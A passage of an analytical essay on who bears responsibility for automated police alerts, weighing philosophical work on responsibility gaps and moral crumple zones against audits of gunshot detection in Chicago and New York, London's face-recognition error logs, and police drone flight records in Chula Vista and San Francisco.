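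However, Sparrow concedes that a weapon that is merely unpredictable resembles long-range artillery. Whoever orders the firing accepts that some shells will land in the wrong place, and remains responsible when they do. A police drone that takes off on a gunshot alert is much closer to the artillery shell than to the aircraft in the example, because it has no purposes of its own and flies to the coordinates it receives. The official who switched on automatic launch is therefore responsible for flights triggered by firecrackers. Responsibility is even clearer when dispatch is mandatory, since a police chief signed the order and people carried it out.

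In Sparrow's account, vendors can also avoid responsibility by telling buyers that a system may choose wrong targets, because the buyers then take on that risk when they use it. A gunshot-detection company that gave a city its false-alert rate at each setting could fairly say that the city accepted the risk of false alerts. That claim is weaker if the company won't let outsiders see its alert logs, but a city that never asked for the rate can't use its lack of knowledge as an excuse.

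Some recent philosophers doubt that the concept of a responsibility gap is very useful. *Responsibility gaps and technology* (2024) attributes the problem to how people think about responsibility, not to advanced technology. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the current concept defective and proposes splitting it into gaps in knowledge and mismatches of control. This division fits police alerts fairly well, because the person who lacks information about an alert is often not the person who lacks the power to refuse it.

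### Why the people who set the rule remain responsible

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make decisions but can't bear full responsibility for them. Simpson and Müller respond that when a child soldier kills, the adults who armed and commanded the child are clearly responsible. Similarly, it is negligent to let a learner drive alone. On this view, a chief who orders armed officers to follow every alert, without finding out how often the alerts are wrong, can't shift the blame to the software.

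Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, also answers Sparrow, arguing that the military chain of command can settle who is responsible for an autonomous weapon. Much of this argument applies to police departments, which also have ranks and written orders. But their chain of command doesn't include the vendor, which may control the threshold.

Simpson and Müller use the example of a bridge to show how responsibility can extend beyond a single organization. An engineer must build the bridge to a required standard, an official inspects it, and drivers must obey the posted weight limit. If a 7-ton truck brings down a bridge with a 5-ton limit, the driver is responsible. If the bridge fails because the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is responsible, and probably the inspector too. Perhaps nobody is responsible if a once-in-300-years flood destroys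 a sound bridge.

Chicago officers who cited an area's general history of gunshot alerts in their stop reports were using the system for something it wasn't built to do, and they or their supervisors were responsible for that. A vendor that fails to meet its contract's detection standard is responsible in the way a careless engineer is. New York sets no such standard for false alerts, so when officers respond to one, nobody can say whether the system did worse than it should have. Simpson and Müller hold that public authorities have a duty to regulate risks that people haven't agreed to and are to blame if they don't, which makes the city responsible in the case of false alerts.

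A single case often can't show whether a system meets its standard. Simpson and Müller describe a malaria drug that ought to cause hallucinations in no more than 1 in 1,000 patients. One patient's hallucination doesn't show whether the drug meets that limit. If it does, the company isn't to blame for selling it, but may still owe the patient compensation. The same could hold for someone officers detain at gunpoint after a false alert. Even if the system's error rate was within a sensible limit, the person was harmed for everyone else's benefit, and the city could compensate them without anyone having to prove negligence. Sinclair proposes strict liability of this kind only for lethal errors by autonomous police devices, but there is no obvious reason to exclude nonlethal harms or harms caused by human officers responding to automated alerts.

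### Four gaps, and a test for closing them

Blaming whoever set the rule answers only one of the questions people ask after a bad dispatch. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) distinguishes four kinds of responsibility that can be missing, and argues that these gaps can arise in large organizations even without machine learning. The table applies these distinctions to police alerts.

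| Kind of responsibility | What can go missing | Mandatory dispatch | Automatic launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who fairly deserves blame | The dispatcher had no choice, and the chief knew nothing of this alert | Nobody acted when the drone took off |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain to one another what they did and why | The dispatcher can cite the order but can't explain the alert | The flight log records a trigger but no reasons |
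| Public accountability | Officials who can explain a decision to the public | The chief can defend the order, but only the vendor can explain the threshold | As with dispatch, and residents may not know that a drone came |
| Active responsibility | People who treat preventing harm as their job | Staff who notice repeated alerts from one noisy building may have no duty to report it | Perhaps nobody is watching for such a pattern |

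Santoni de Sio and Mecacci criticize Simpson and Müller for making the acceptable level of failure sound like a question for engineers. Experts may sincerely believe they did everything reasonable, while the public, knowing the same facts, would disagree. The threshold example supports this criticism, since engineers' training doesn't teach them whether avoiding one missed shooting is worth five false dispatches or ten. Simpson and Müller say that the required level of reliability is partly a moral judgment, so the disagreement is mostly about who should make it.

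Digital systems can also move discretion to people whom the public can't easily question. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci draw on research into government agencies, where programmers and data analysts, often at private companies, now make many of the choices once left to caseworkers. Mandatory dispatch closely follows this pattern. To make responses consistent, a police chief may take away dispatchers' discretion, but the vendor's reviewers keep theirs.

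Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose a test that they call tracing. For each relevant action of a system, at least one person should understand what the system can and can't do, know that they may have to answer for it, and be able to fulfill that role. Combining one person's knowledge with another's authority doesn't pass the test. Chicago's arrangement probably failed, because the vendor's staff knew the classifier but didn't write the dispatch order, and the chief could change the order but may not have known how the system chose its alerts.

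The body-camera launches in Miami Beach do better because the officer who asks for a drone knows why, and control room staff can watch the flight. If a gunshot sensor launched the same drone, there would be either no one in the officer's place or only a reviewer who had heard the audio clip but knew nothing about the situation on the street.

A department could try to pass the test by naming a responsible officer for every automatic launch. Nyholm and Lang defend a similar idea for medical AI. They argue that people in charge of an opaque system should voluntarily take some responsibility for its errors, even when they aren't strictly to blame. A chief might do this by promising in advance to investigate and explain every false launch. The promise would be much weaker if the chief assigned it to a junior officer who couldn't change the trigger.

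### Blame for the nearest person

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes what might happen to that junior officer. A moral crumple zone is a person with limited control over an automated system who takes the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

In 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania shut off pumps that were cooling an overheating reactor. They thought the reactor contained too much water, because the control room had no direct gauge of its water level and the indicator they relied on gave a misleading reading. Managers had also left a recurring filter problem unsolved. Early newspaper reports nevertheless blamed human error. Elish finds a similar pattern after Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing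 228 people. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots used to monitoring an automated aircraft suddenly had to fly it. The official investigation described several causes, but American headlines focused on the pilots.

Under mandatory dispatch, the dispatcher is an obvious candidate for what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. The officer is a harder case. An alert that reads "gunshots" resembles the misleading gauge at Three Mile Island, since it doesn't show that alerts like this one are right perhaps 12% of the time. After a shooting, investigators may study the officer's last few seconds and never look at the threshold. But the officer still decided whether to fire. Elish grants that the Three Mile Island operators made the accident worse, and she argues that designers and managers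 should share the blame. It would be a mistake to use her concept to excuse an officer who had time to see that nobody was armed.

Automatic launch may produce fewer scapegoats than a human approval step does. Elish contrasts her main cases with the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The technicians saw a message suggesting that no dose had been delivered, and investigators had already assigned the fault to the manufacturer by the time the accidents became public. Similarly, if nobody was at the controls of a drone, the department and vendor have no operator to blame. A pilot in Omaha who approves a launch within 20 seconds is much more exposed to blame. Current federal rules increase that exposure by holding the remote pilot responsible for safe flight. Elish describes a similar rule that makes an airliner's captain directly responsible for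 operating an aircraft that software mostly flies.

The evidence for moral crumple zones comes from a few famous accidents. These show that the pattern exists, but not how common it is. Elish writes about public blame in the United States, not legal liability. A newspaper might blame a dispatcher whom no court would hold liable, or the reverse.

### Whether a human reviewer helps

Requiring a person to approve a machine's decisions could make matters worse if the people near the machine take the blame for it. Green (2021) argues this in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, which surveys 41 policy documents, 23 of them proposed or enacted laws. According to Green, most of the evidence suggests that people can't reliably do what such policies expect, such as catching an algorithm's mistakes. The requirement still reassures the public, so agencies can more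 easily adopt a bad system and blame its errors on the people overseeing it.

SoundThinking's reviewers fit the argument because having them makes it easier for a city to defend sending police to every alert. A drone pilot's approval could make launches easier to defend in the same way. Sparrow raises a related worry about fighter pilots who choose targets from icons that software has labeled friend or enemy. The pilot makes the final decision, but someone must still answer for the labels. A drone pilot who sees a gunshot marker on a map is in much the same position.

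The case for human judgment is older than automated detection systems, and Green presents it fairly. Public officials who deal with individuals face situations that the people who wrote the rules did not foresee, and people reasonably want decisions about them to take account of their circumstances. On New Year's Eve, for example, a dispatcher knows that many people are setting off fireworks, which a dispatch order written in July does not account for. But a dispatcher who is allowed to decline alerts may also start to treat gunfire as less important in some neighborhoods than in others, without quite noticing. This risk is serious, and it is the best argument for mandatory dispatch.

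Defenders of review can also reply that a reviewer only has to do better than the alternative. In the invented example, the alternative is moving from setting A to setting B, which removes 380 of the 475 false alerts (80%), loses 50 of the 450 true ones (11%), and requires no staff. A reviewer who rejected 400 false alerts and 40 true ones at setting A would leave 410 true and 75 false, which is better than the 400 true and 95 false left by setting B. A reviewer who approved everything would leave precision at 49% and only add a name to the record. One who rejected half the alerts at random would also leave precision at 49%, but would miss 225 more shootings.

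This standard is demanding, but a reviewer may have information that the classifier lacks, such as a 911 call, a street camera or a permit for a fireworks show. A reviewer who hears only the same two seconds of audio has much less of an advantage. Experiments can measure how well people do with each kind of information. A reviewer who spots an error must also be willing to act on it. In London, officers doubted Shaun Thompson's face match but still questioned him.

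Green would still allow human review, but an agency would have to justify the algorithm in writing, show evidence that any proposed review works, and obtain public approval before using the system. Under this proposal, a city that wanted to use gunshot detection would have to publish something like the comparison between settings A and B and defend its choice. A reviewer in another state can't bring the threshold before officials whom voters can remove, but this process would.

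Approving a threshold in advance can't prevent a particular bad dispatch. Even if a council decides, after a good debate, that 7.6 false dispatches per additional shooting is acceptable, one of those dispatches might send armed officers to a birthday party with firecrackers. If a neighbor has already called to explain the noise, the dispatcher needs the authority to cancel the dispatch.

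## Audits of how often alerts are right

How often a dispatcher would need that authority depends on how many alerts are wrong. Nobody has a good count of wrong alerts from gunshot sensors. Auditors in Chicago and New York instead counted how often police found evidence when they arrived. London's police keep better records of their face recognition errors.

### What police found in Chicago

The Chicago Office of Inspector General used data from the city's emergency dispatch office, which recorded 50,176 dispatched ShotSpotter alerts between January 1, 2020, and May 31, 2021. Officers were supposed to report the outcome after a response, and the dispatch office entered a code for it. The inspector general's staff counted 4,556 alerts with codes for offenses that usually involve a gun, such as reckless firing (1,622), aggravated battery with a handgun (1,131) and murder (242).

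Those 4,556 alerts were 9.1% of all dispatched alerts, but 10.9% of the 41,830 that had an outcome code. WTTW News' *ShotSpotter Alerts 'Rarely' Lead to Evidence of Gun Crime* (2021) mistakenly gives 9.1% as the share among alerts with a recorded outcome. The 8,346 missing codes could matter more than this difference suggests. If every alert without a code had been a gun crime, the share of dispatched alerts with evidence of one would have been 26%, still a minority.

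One shooting can set off several alerts, and the dispatch database lists 8,379 ShotSpotter events as duplicates. The inspector general kept them because officers had been sent to each one. That makes sense for measuring how often police responded, but it lowers the success rate if officers filed only one crime report per shooting. The number of duplicates is close to the number of alerts without an outcome, so they may mostly be the same records. If so, 10.9% is the fairer figure.

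The codes also measure gun crime, which isn't quite the same as gunfire. If officers found a man with an illegal pistol but no sign that anyone had fired it, that case would have counted toward the 4,556. Officers might have recorded a bullet hole in a parked car as criminal damage, but the count left out all 766 criminal damage cases. Officers used the most common code, "Other Police Service," for 29,480 alerts, or 70.5% of those with an outcome. That code is broad enough to cover a firework or an empty street, so it can't separate false alerts from real shots that left no trace.

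Lawyers at the MacArthur Justice Center had reported a similar result three months earlier, in a brief supporting Michael Williams, the Chicago man jailed on a murder charge. They used the same kind of dispatch data, from July 1, 2019, to April 14, 2021. According to the inspector general's summary, they found that 85.6% of responses to ShotSpotter alerts led to no criminal case report of any kind, so 14.4% did. The inspector general's figure for crimes of any kind was 13.2% of the alerts with a recorded outcome. Because the periods overlap and the data came from the same office, the similar results are good evidence that the arithmetic is right, but not that the records are accurate.

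The inspector general also found that officers had filed at least one report of an investigatory stop, a brief detention on suspicion, under the same event number as 1,056 of the alerts (2.1%). They stopped 1,740 people in all, and as many as seven after a single alert. They patted someone down after 825 of these alerts and recovered a gun after 152.

The true number of stops was probably higher, because another 1,366 stop reports mentioned ShotSpotter but had an event number that matched no alert. The inspector general's staff read 72 of these reports, one from each district with sensors in each quarter. In 13, the officer identified a specific alert in the text. In 10, the officer cited the large number of alerts in the area as a reason for the stop or for something done during it. One of these officers stopped a man who had sworn at the police and had a heavy object in his sweatshirt pocket.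 The officer wrote that the object could be a gun because of the many ShotSpotter alerts and gang activity nearby. A pat-down found no weapon. Only one of the ten stops led to an arrest, of a man who threw a loaded gun onto a roof as he ran.

Ten reports are too few to estimate reliably how common this was, but they show that a false alert can do harm after the officers have left. An alert adds to the area's count whether or not anyone fired a gun, so a vendor that lowers its trigger threshold also makes residents look more suspicious.

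### New York and the unconfirmed alerts

The New York City Comptroller published a similar audit in June 2024. The auditors first reviewed July 2022, which had the lowest score under the city's contract that fiscal year, and September 2022, the most recent month available. Police confirmed 20% of July's alerts and 17% of September's as shootings. These shares seemed low, so the auditors added January to June 2023, when the monthly share ranged from 8% to 13%. They chose the months deliberately and warned that the results can't be projected to other months.

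July 2022 was the worst of these months by the contract's measure, but it had the highest share of confirmed shootings. One month could be a coincidence, but false alerts can raise the score, so there is no particular reason to expect it to track how reliable the alerts are.

| Audit | Period | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago Office of Inspector General | January 2020 to May 2021 | 50,176 dispatched alerts | 9.1% with evidence of a gun crime |
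| Same audit | Same period | 41,830 alerts with a recorded outcome | 10.9% with evidence of a gun crime |
| MacArthur Justice Center | July 2019 to mid-April 2021 | Police responses to alerts in Chicago | 14.4% with a report of any crime |
| New York City Comptroller | July and September 2022, January to June 2023 | Alerts in each month | 8% to 20% confirmed as shootings |

The New York police rejected confirmed shootings as a measure of the system because the count includes only what officers learned in their first investigation. The vendor, SoundThinking, also argued that the audit used the wrong metrics, Smart Cities Dive reported. It sent the comptroller a 47-page reply disputing conclusions it called misleading, according to TipRanks' *SoundThinking calls conclusions in NYC Comptroller audit report misleading*.

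The police have a point, but they can't support it well because they don't track which unconfirmed alerts later turn out to be shootings. When the comptroller's auditors recommended publishing the share of confirmed alerts and the number of missed shootings, the department replied that people unfamiliar with the data might misinterpret it. It also said it was open to a better performance standard but that nobody had given it one.

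Defenders of unconfirmed alerts usually argue that most people who hear gunfire don't call the police. The Chicago police told WTTW News that ShotSpotter had detected hundreds of shootings that would otherwise have gone unreported. The Chicago inspector general cites the best-known evidence of this underreporting, a 2016 finding by the economists Jillian Carr and Jennifer Doleac that only 12.4% of shots-fired incidents in Washington, DC, led to a 911 call. If that figure is right, the absence of a call is weak evidence that an alert was false.

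However, Carr and Doleac counted gunfire using ShotSpotter data, so their call rate assumes that the system's detections were correct. Suppose that nobody called 911 about the false ones. Then

share of detections with a call = precision × share of real gunfire with a call.

The left side is 12.4%, so residents reported 12.4% of gunfire if every detection was real, about 25% if half were, and about 50% if a quarter were. All three fit the Washington data equally well. The 12.4% reporting rate therefore can't be used to show that unconfirmed alerts are mostly real, because it is correct only if they are.

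The sensors may also change how often people call. A study in St. Louis, which the inspector general also cites, found that calls about gunfire fell by about 30% after the city installed ShotSpotter. Residents who know about the microphones may reasonably decide they don't need to call.

New York's data allow a slightly better test because police there count a 911 report of a shooting as confirmation. Police confirmed 122 of the 940 alerts in June 2023, and the auditors found that 89 of those 122 had a matching 911 call. If police applied their rule consistently, none of the other 851 alerts had a matching call, and officers found evidence of a shooting after 33 of them, or about 4%.

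If nearly all of those 851 alerts were real, police found no evidence after 96% of the shootings that nobody reported by phone. Dispatch records suggest officers did more than drive past, since an average of 32 minutes passed between the first officers' arrival and the end of the investigation for an unconfirmed alert. Most semi-automatic pistols eject a casing with each shot. Casings do get lost in grass or picked up, revolvers don't eject them when fired, and a person who fires once into the air may leave no other evidence. Still, these reasons don't seem enough to explain why police found evidence only 4% of the time. A fair number of the unconfirmed alerts were probably false, although the data can't show whether it was a third of them or most.

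### How a system can be 97% accurate

ShotSpotter responded to the Chicago report by citing an earlier audit that found it 97% accurate. The company also said the inspector general's findings did not reflect badly on its accuracy, WTTW News reported. That is true in a narrow sense, because the inspector general measured how often police found evidence, not how often the alerts were right.

A bigger problem with the 97% figure is that it is based on the errors police departments report to the company, so an alert that nobody complains about counts as correct. In an invented example, a system sends 1,000 alerts, 400 of them false, and misses 100 shootings. If police report 10 of the false alerts and 20 of the missed shootings, the other 390 false alerts count as correct.

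| | All errors | Errors that police reported |
|---|---|---|
| False alerts | 400 | 10 |
| Missed shootings | 100 | 20 |
| Correct alerts | 600 | 990 |
| Correct alerts as a share of alerts plus missed shootings | 55% | 97% |

In this example, errors can go unreported without anyone lying. An officer who finds an empty street at 3 a.m. has nothing definite to report and other calls waiting. If an officer finds a spent firecracker, the vendor learns of it only if the officer records it and someone in the department passes it on.

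New York's records show how much such a score depends on what police record and report. If police there had reported to the company the 5% of alerts they marked as unfounded in June 2023, the score for that month could not have been higher than 95%, even if every other alert was real and the microphones missed nothing. In Chicago, where officers closed most alerts under a catch-all code, the same software could have scored better simply because police recorded less detail. One month in one city doesn't disprove an average across all of the company's customers, but a score that improves when officers record less is not a good basis for a mandatory dispatch rule.

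### What would settle it

The most direct way to test for missed shootings is to fire real guns at known times and places and see which shots the system reports. *Chicago watchdog harshly criticizes ShotSpotter system* (Babwin, 2021) summarizes an Associated Press investigation that found ShotSpotter can miss live gunfire right under its microphones and can mistake fireworks or a backfiring car for gunshots. The investigation shows that both kinds of error happen, but measuring how often would take a planned series of shots.

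The results would depend on which shots were tested. New York's performance standard covers only outdoor gunfire without a silencer, from standard rounds larger than .25 caliber, and requires the system to locate it to within 25 meters. A test limited to those conditions would show whether the vendor had met its contract, but residents would also want to know how well the system detects indoor gunfire and smaller rounds. The company's reviewers shouldn't know when the test is taking place, since they might be quicker to label a doubtful sound as gunfire if they were expecting shots.

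Testers can't measure false alerts by firing guns. They would need to make other loud sounds, such as by setting off fireworks or running nail guns, and count how many triggered alerts. Even then, they wouldn't know the system's precision in a given city, because precision also depends on how common each sound is there. In the invented example of settings A and B, setting A's precision falls from 49% to 15% in the quieter district.

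A thorough investigation of a random sample of real alerts is still missing. A city could pick 300 over a year and have a separate team follow up on each one by searching in daylight, knocking on doors and collecting video from private cameras. The team would still fail to classify some alerts, but if it left 10% unresolved instead of 82%, the range of possible precision would shrink from 82 percentage points to 10. If the team confirmed 40% as gunfire and traced 50% to something else, the city would know that its precision was between 40% and 50% and could decide whether that was good enough for an armed response.

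Auditing alerts would cost money, but not a lot compared with the system. New York had paid the vendor $45.4 million by mid-2023, and its officers spent about 427 hours on unconfirmed and unfounded alerts in June 2023 alone. The auditors asked the police to do a more thorough evaluation before renewing the contract in December 2024. In June 2024, almost six months before the renewal, the department answered that it couldn't feasibly do one in time.

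### London's published threshold and error counts

The Metropolitan Police publish the trigger threshold and the number of false alerts for every deployment of live face recognition. Their log, *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), has a row for each location and day. The threshold was 0.64 in every row from January 6 to October 16, while the watchlist grew from about 16,800 people to 18,600. Anyone can therefore check whether the force has changed the threshold, which residents of Chicago or New York could not do for their cities' gunshot-detection microphones.

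The rows in London's log add up to about 2,880 alerts, 17 of them false, so roughly 99.4% were correct. The log divides alerts into "true" and "false," and police put all 49 unconfirmed alerts under "true," which is open to fair objection. A few rows also have unclassified alerts, including all seven in one row for Bromley. If all 49 unconfirmed alerts and the dozen or so unclassified ones were false, about 97% of the alerts would still be correct. In New York, the range for the share of correct alerts in June 2023 was 13% to 95%.

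London's police deserve credit for publishing the counts, but some of this difference exists because their alerts are easier to verify. Officers stand near the camera and can check a person's identity within minutes, while the patrol sent to a gunshot alert may have nobody to ask.

The Metropolitan Police prefers to advertise its false alerts as a share of all faces scanned. *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (Metropolitan Police, 2025), which announced the force's latest annual report, gives 10 false alerts from more than three million faces in the year to September 2025, a rate of 0.0003%. *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report* (Jacques, 2025) gives a total of 2,077 alerts for the same period, so about 0.5% of alerts, or 1 in 208, were false. That share is still low, but it is about 1,500 times the advertised rate.

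The false alert rate per face measures how likely the system is to flag a passer-by by mistake. An officer looking at an alert needs the rate per alert, which can be much higher. At Cricklewood on August 3, 2026, the system scanned about 3,500 faces and sent officers six alerts, one of them false. The log gives the false alert rate as 0.028%, but the rate per alert was one in six. In a row for Uxbridge, the log's rate is too low by a factor of 100, apparently because someone forgot to convert a fraction into a percentage, and the error seems to have gone unnoticed.

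A trial at London railway stations is an extreme example of this contrast. By June 2026, the British Transport Police, a separate force, had scanned over 330,000 faces and received one alert, which was false, according to *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), a post by Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against the technology. Liang (2026) reports in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* that the total later passed 500,000 faces, still with one false match and no arrests directly from the system, at a cost of £320,000. One error in 500,000 faces is a lower rate than the Metropolitan Police's, but as of June, every alert the system had sent was wrong. The error rate per face can be low simply because the cameras scanned a great many people.

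The log omits missed matches, which are people on the watchlist who walked past without setting off an alert. Police can't count these on an ordinary day because they don't know who was there, but they can estimate them by adding volunteers' photographs to the list and sending the volunteers past the camera. An evaluation of the system used by police in Essex, east of London, found that it recognized between 86% of white men and 94% of Black men at the tested setting, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police trial*. It therefore missed up to 14% of the people it was looking for, depending on the group. Londoners know the threshold and the false alerts, but without a similar figure for 0.64 they don't know how many more wanted people the force would miss by raising the threshold or catch by lowering it.

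The log doesn't record ethnicity either. In the year covered by the annual report, eight of the 10 people wrongly flagged were Black. The force said the sample was very small and the result was not statistically significant, according to BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. Whether that is right depends on what share of the people who walked past were Black. If half were, eight or more of 10 false alerts would involve Black people about 5% of the time by chance. If 30% were, this would happen only about 0.2% of the time, so chance would be a very unlikely explanation. The 17 false alerts in the 2026 log would help to answer this if the force published the ethnicity of the people involved.

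Of the 10 people wrongly flagged, police did not stop four, spoke to the other six for under five minutes each, and arrested none. In the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*, the commissioner, Sir Mark Rowley, later gave a figure of 12 false alerts, apparently for the calendar year 2025. There were 17 in the first nine and a half months of 2026, but the number of alerts has also grown, and with so few errors the difference could easily be chance.

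A correct alert in London means only that the person is on the watchlist. The list includes people police want to arrest and people who must obey court conditions, such as registered sex offenders. Big Brother Watch (2025) objected that most of the people flagged were not wanted for arrest. The force's numbers are consistent with this, since its 2,077 alerts led to 962 arrests. At Tooting on March 26, 2026, police recorded all 15 alerts as correct. They made two arrests and took no action in 12 cases.

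## Flight logs and the spread of drones and sensors to new uses

London's police publish how many alerts each face recognition deployment produced. American drone programs tend to publish flight logs instead, often with a stated reason for each flight. Critics say police win approval for drones as an emergency tool and then fly them for almost anything. Readers can use the logs to partly test this claim of mission creep, but only by comparing them with what officials originally approved.

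### Chula Vista's flights

Chula Vista, a California city near the Mexican border, started the first drone as first responder program in the United States in October 2018. Police there used drones on about 1,000 calls in 2019 and 4,600 in 2023, or 5% of all calls for service that year, according to Government Technology's *Drone Cops*, an analysis of the city's public data. The program had made nearly 24,000 flights by January, when inewsource (2026) reviewed police drones across San Diego County.

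A program can grow this much and stay within the uses the city approved, so the reasons for the flights matter more than the number. Disturbances involving a person were the largest category in Government Technology's data, at nearly 12% of drone dispatches. Mental health evaluations made up 6%, domestic violence 5%, and welfare checks 3%. If disturbances, mental health evaluations and welfare checks count as low-risk, so did at least a fifth of the flights. But a call about a disturbance can turn out to be loud music or the start of a stabbing, and the caller often can't tell which.

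These flights are hard to call mission creep, because the Chula Vista Police Department (2020), in an account of the program's origins, named mental health crises and "common" calls among the problems it wanted drones to help with. It explained that officers often need to see how someone is behaving before they can help. The department wrote this about two years after the first flights, so it may have been describing what the program had become. On its current *Drone Program* page, the department refers to "thousands of emergencies," which would lead a resident to expect a narrower program.

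At the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, Chula Vista police used drones to broadcast public health announcements to homeless encampments, a possible case of mission creep. Axios' *Chula Vista is pioneering police drones* (2024) mentions this in its summary of a WIRED investigation. The department stresses that its drones respond to 911 calls and don't look for suspicious activity. WIRED analyzed about 10,000 flights from July 2021 to September 2023 and couldn't tie about one in ten to a specific call. Some of those flights may have been responses to legitimate requests from officers, but the public had no way to check.

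The San Diego television station CBS 8 obtained records of 8,883 flights between January 2022 and mid-February 2024, more than 11 a day. For about 1,000 of them (11%), the department gave the reason only as "protected call type." It declined to explain the label, citing a lawsuit, so the public can't tell whether those flights were for serious or minor incidents. The label evidently didn't cover every sensitive crime, because the same records listed homicides, prostitution and a weapon at a school.

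WIRED also found that the drones' routes put poorer residents in the footage far more often than wealthier ones. Police may have chosen to watch poorer neighborhoods, or those neighborhoods may make more 911 calls. Comparing flights per call would help to separate the two explanations. But that comparison wouldn't help people who live between a launch site and a busy street. They have drones overhead because of where the department put its rooftop docks, even if nobody on their block calls the police.

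Some of the evidence goes against mission creep. Anthony Molina, a Chula Vista police sergeant, told Government Technology that privacy concerns had led the department to begin limiting which calls it sends drones to. Its policy also prohibits general patrol flights. But the department chose to narrow the program itself, and could presumably reverse that choice on its own.

### The benefits police claim

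Speed is the benefit of drones with the most data. Brookhaven, Georgia, sent drones to over 1,700 calls in 2024, and they arrived first at 72% of those calls, with an average response time of 70 seconds, according to CJTTEC. In Chula Vista, drones took about 3.5 minutes to reach the most urgent calls in 2024, while patrol cars took nearly 8 minutes. These comparisons somewhat overstate the benefit of drones. Operators choose calls where a drone can be useful, so Brookhaven's 72% doesn't apply to calls in general. Drones also can't physically intervene when they arrive first, for example to separate two people who are fighting.

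The benefit could be larger in New York, where CJTTEC reports that the average police response time rose from 18 minutes in 2019 to 33 in 2023. A drone would show a dispatcher the scene half an hour before an officer arrived. The caller would still wait 33 minutes for an officer, unless drones freed up enough officers by clearing other calls.

Police in Arlington, Texas, told CJTTEC that their drones clear some calls before officers arrive. In Oceanside, California, which began its program in August 2025, an officer at the station launches a drone from a downtown roof four days a week, typically for reported crimes. The drone goes to 20 to 30 calls a week, and the lieutenant in charge told inewsource that nearly a third of them then needed no officer. That would save seven to ten visits a week. However, some minor calls might never have received an officer anyway, and sending a drone to one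 of those would add surveillance without saving a visit.

Counts of arrests involving Chula Vista's drones differ widely by source. Government Technology reports that the drones have "assisted" in 3,038 arrests since 2018, or about 15 for every 100 calls. CBS 8 found that only 21 of 8,883 flights resulted in an arrest or citation. The most likely explanation is that the larger number includes any arrest on a call where a drone was present, while the smaller one covers outcomes credited to the flight itself. Two-thirds of the flights in CBS 8's data were to assist officers, who would normally get the credit. Neither figure measures how many people would have escaped without the drone.

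The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Philadelphia police said drones had been the main source of information in 15 arrests by mid-February 2026 but wouldn't name the people arrested or the alleged crimes. San Francisco police credit drones with a large role in reducing the city's crime, according to KTVU's *Growing privacy concerns over SFPD drone program* (2026). But the city added plate readers and other cameras in the same period, so the overall crime rate can't show what the drones contributed.

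The most important claim about drones and false alerts is that a drone can prevent a shooting by showing that a reported gun is a phone or a lighter. In Chula Vista, a caller reported a man waving a gun outside a taco restaurant. A drone arrived in 84 seconds, according to The Marshall Project's *It's a Bird. It's a Plane. It's the Police*, and its operator saw the man light a cigarette with the "gun" and told the officers before they got there. A drone could provide the same benefit after a false alert from a weapon-detection camera. But Government Technology and inewsource also describe this incident, and a police official was recounting it to a newspaper in 2020, so its repetition over the years doesn't establish that drones reduce police use of force overall.

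At a meeting of California's Santa Ana Police Oversight Commission (2026), a commissioner asked whether any data supported that claim. A police commander said there were currently none.

A randomized trial could test whether drones reduce police use of force. Whenever a suitable call came in and a drone was ready, software would decide at random whether to offer it to the operator. Researchers would then compare how often officers used force, pointed a gun or injured someone in the two groups of calls, including calls that no officer attended. If officers used force on 1% of such calls and drones halved that rate, the trial would need about 4,700 calls in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, or roughly one year of Chula Vista's flights. If drones reduced the rate by only a quarter, it would need about 22,000 calls in each group, or close to five years of flights, so several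 cities would have to pool their data.

Oceanside already goes without a drone three days a week, though a department that believes drones save lives may think it wrong to withhold one at random. Comparing similar calls on days with and without the drone would cost almost nothing, but it would be a weaker test than random withholding because weekends differ from weekdays.

### San Francisco's drones, from pursuits to patrols

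San Francisco's program is newer than Chula Vista's and has grown faster. In March 2024, voters passed Proposition E, which allowed police drones and exempted them from the city's ordinary surveillance law. California law still required the Board of Supervisors, the city's elected council, to approve the purposes of the flights. The policy it approved in 2024 listed vehicle pursuits, active criminal investigations and other uses, but not patrol, according to the San Francisco Public Defender's *Letter Opposing DGO 10.12* (2026), which argues against a broader drone order.

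San Francisco police flew dozens of drone missions a month in mid-2024 and more than 600 in February 2026, according to flight logs analyzed in *A look at SFPD's new drone program* (Melendez and Myers, 2026). The most common reasons were stolen vehicles, robbery, burglary, reports of a person with a gun, and car break-ins, all of which fit the approved policy reasonably well. The flights were concentrated in the Mission, South of Market and the Tenderloin. *SF drone surveillance* (San Francisco Bay View, 2026) reports 1,391 flights for January and February, up 673% from a year earlier, but that total probably includes training flights, of which there were 274 in January alone.

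Other flights are harder to reconcile with the policy. Gazetteer SF found that police had flown drones over large gatherings and logged the flights as a "command authorized special event," with no public safety reason. According to the public defender's letter, which cites the San Francisco Chronicle, drones spent more than five hours over the city's Pride celebrations in June 2024. The drone policy that the supervisors later approved is dated more than two months after those flights.

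The department's own report for 2025 listed about 1,122 deployments, including patrols. In June 2026, the supervisors unanimously approved that report and the "continued use of the equipment" as it described. The public defender argues that this approval was invalid because state law requires an ordinance before a new use begins, and the supervisors passed only a resolution afterward. Defenders of the program can reply that elected officials saw how police were using the drones and agreed to it. Even if the resolution was lawful, the supervisors were approving an expansion of drone use that police had begun months earlier.

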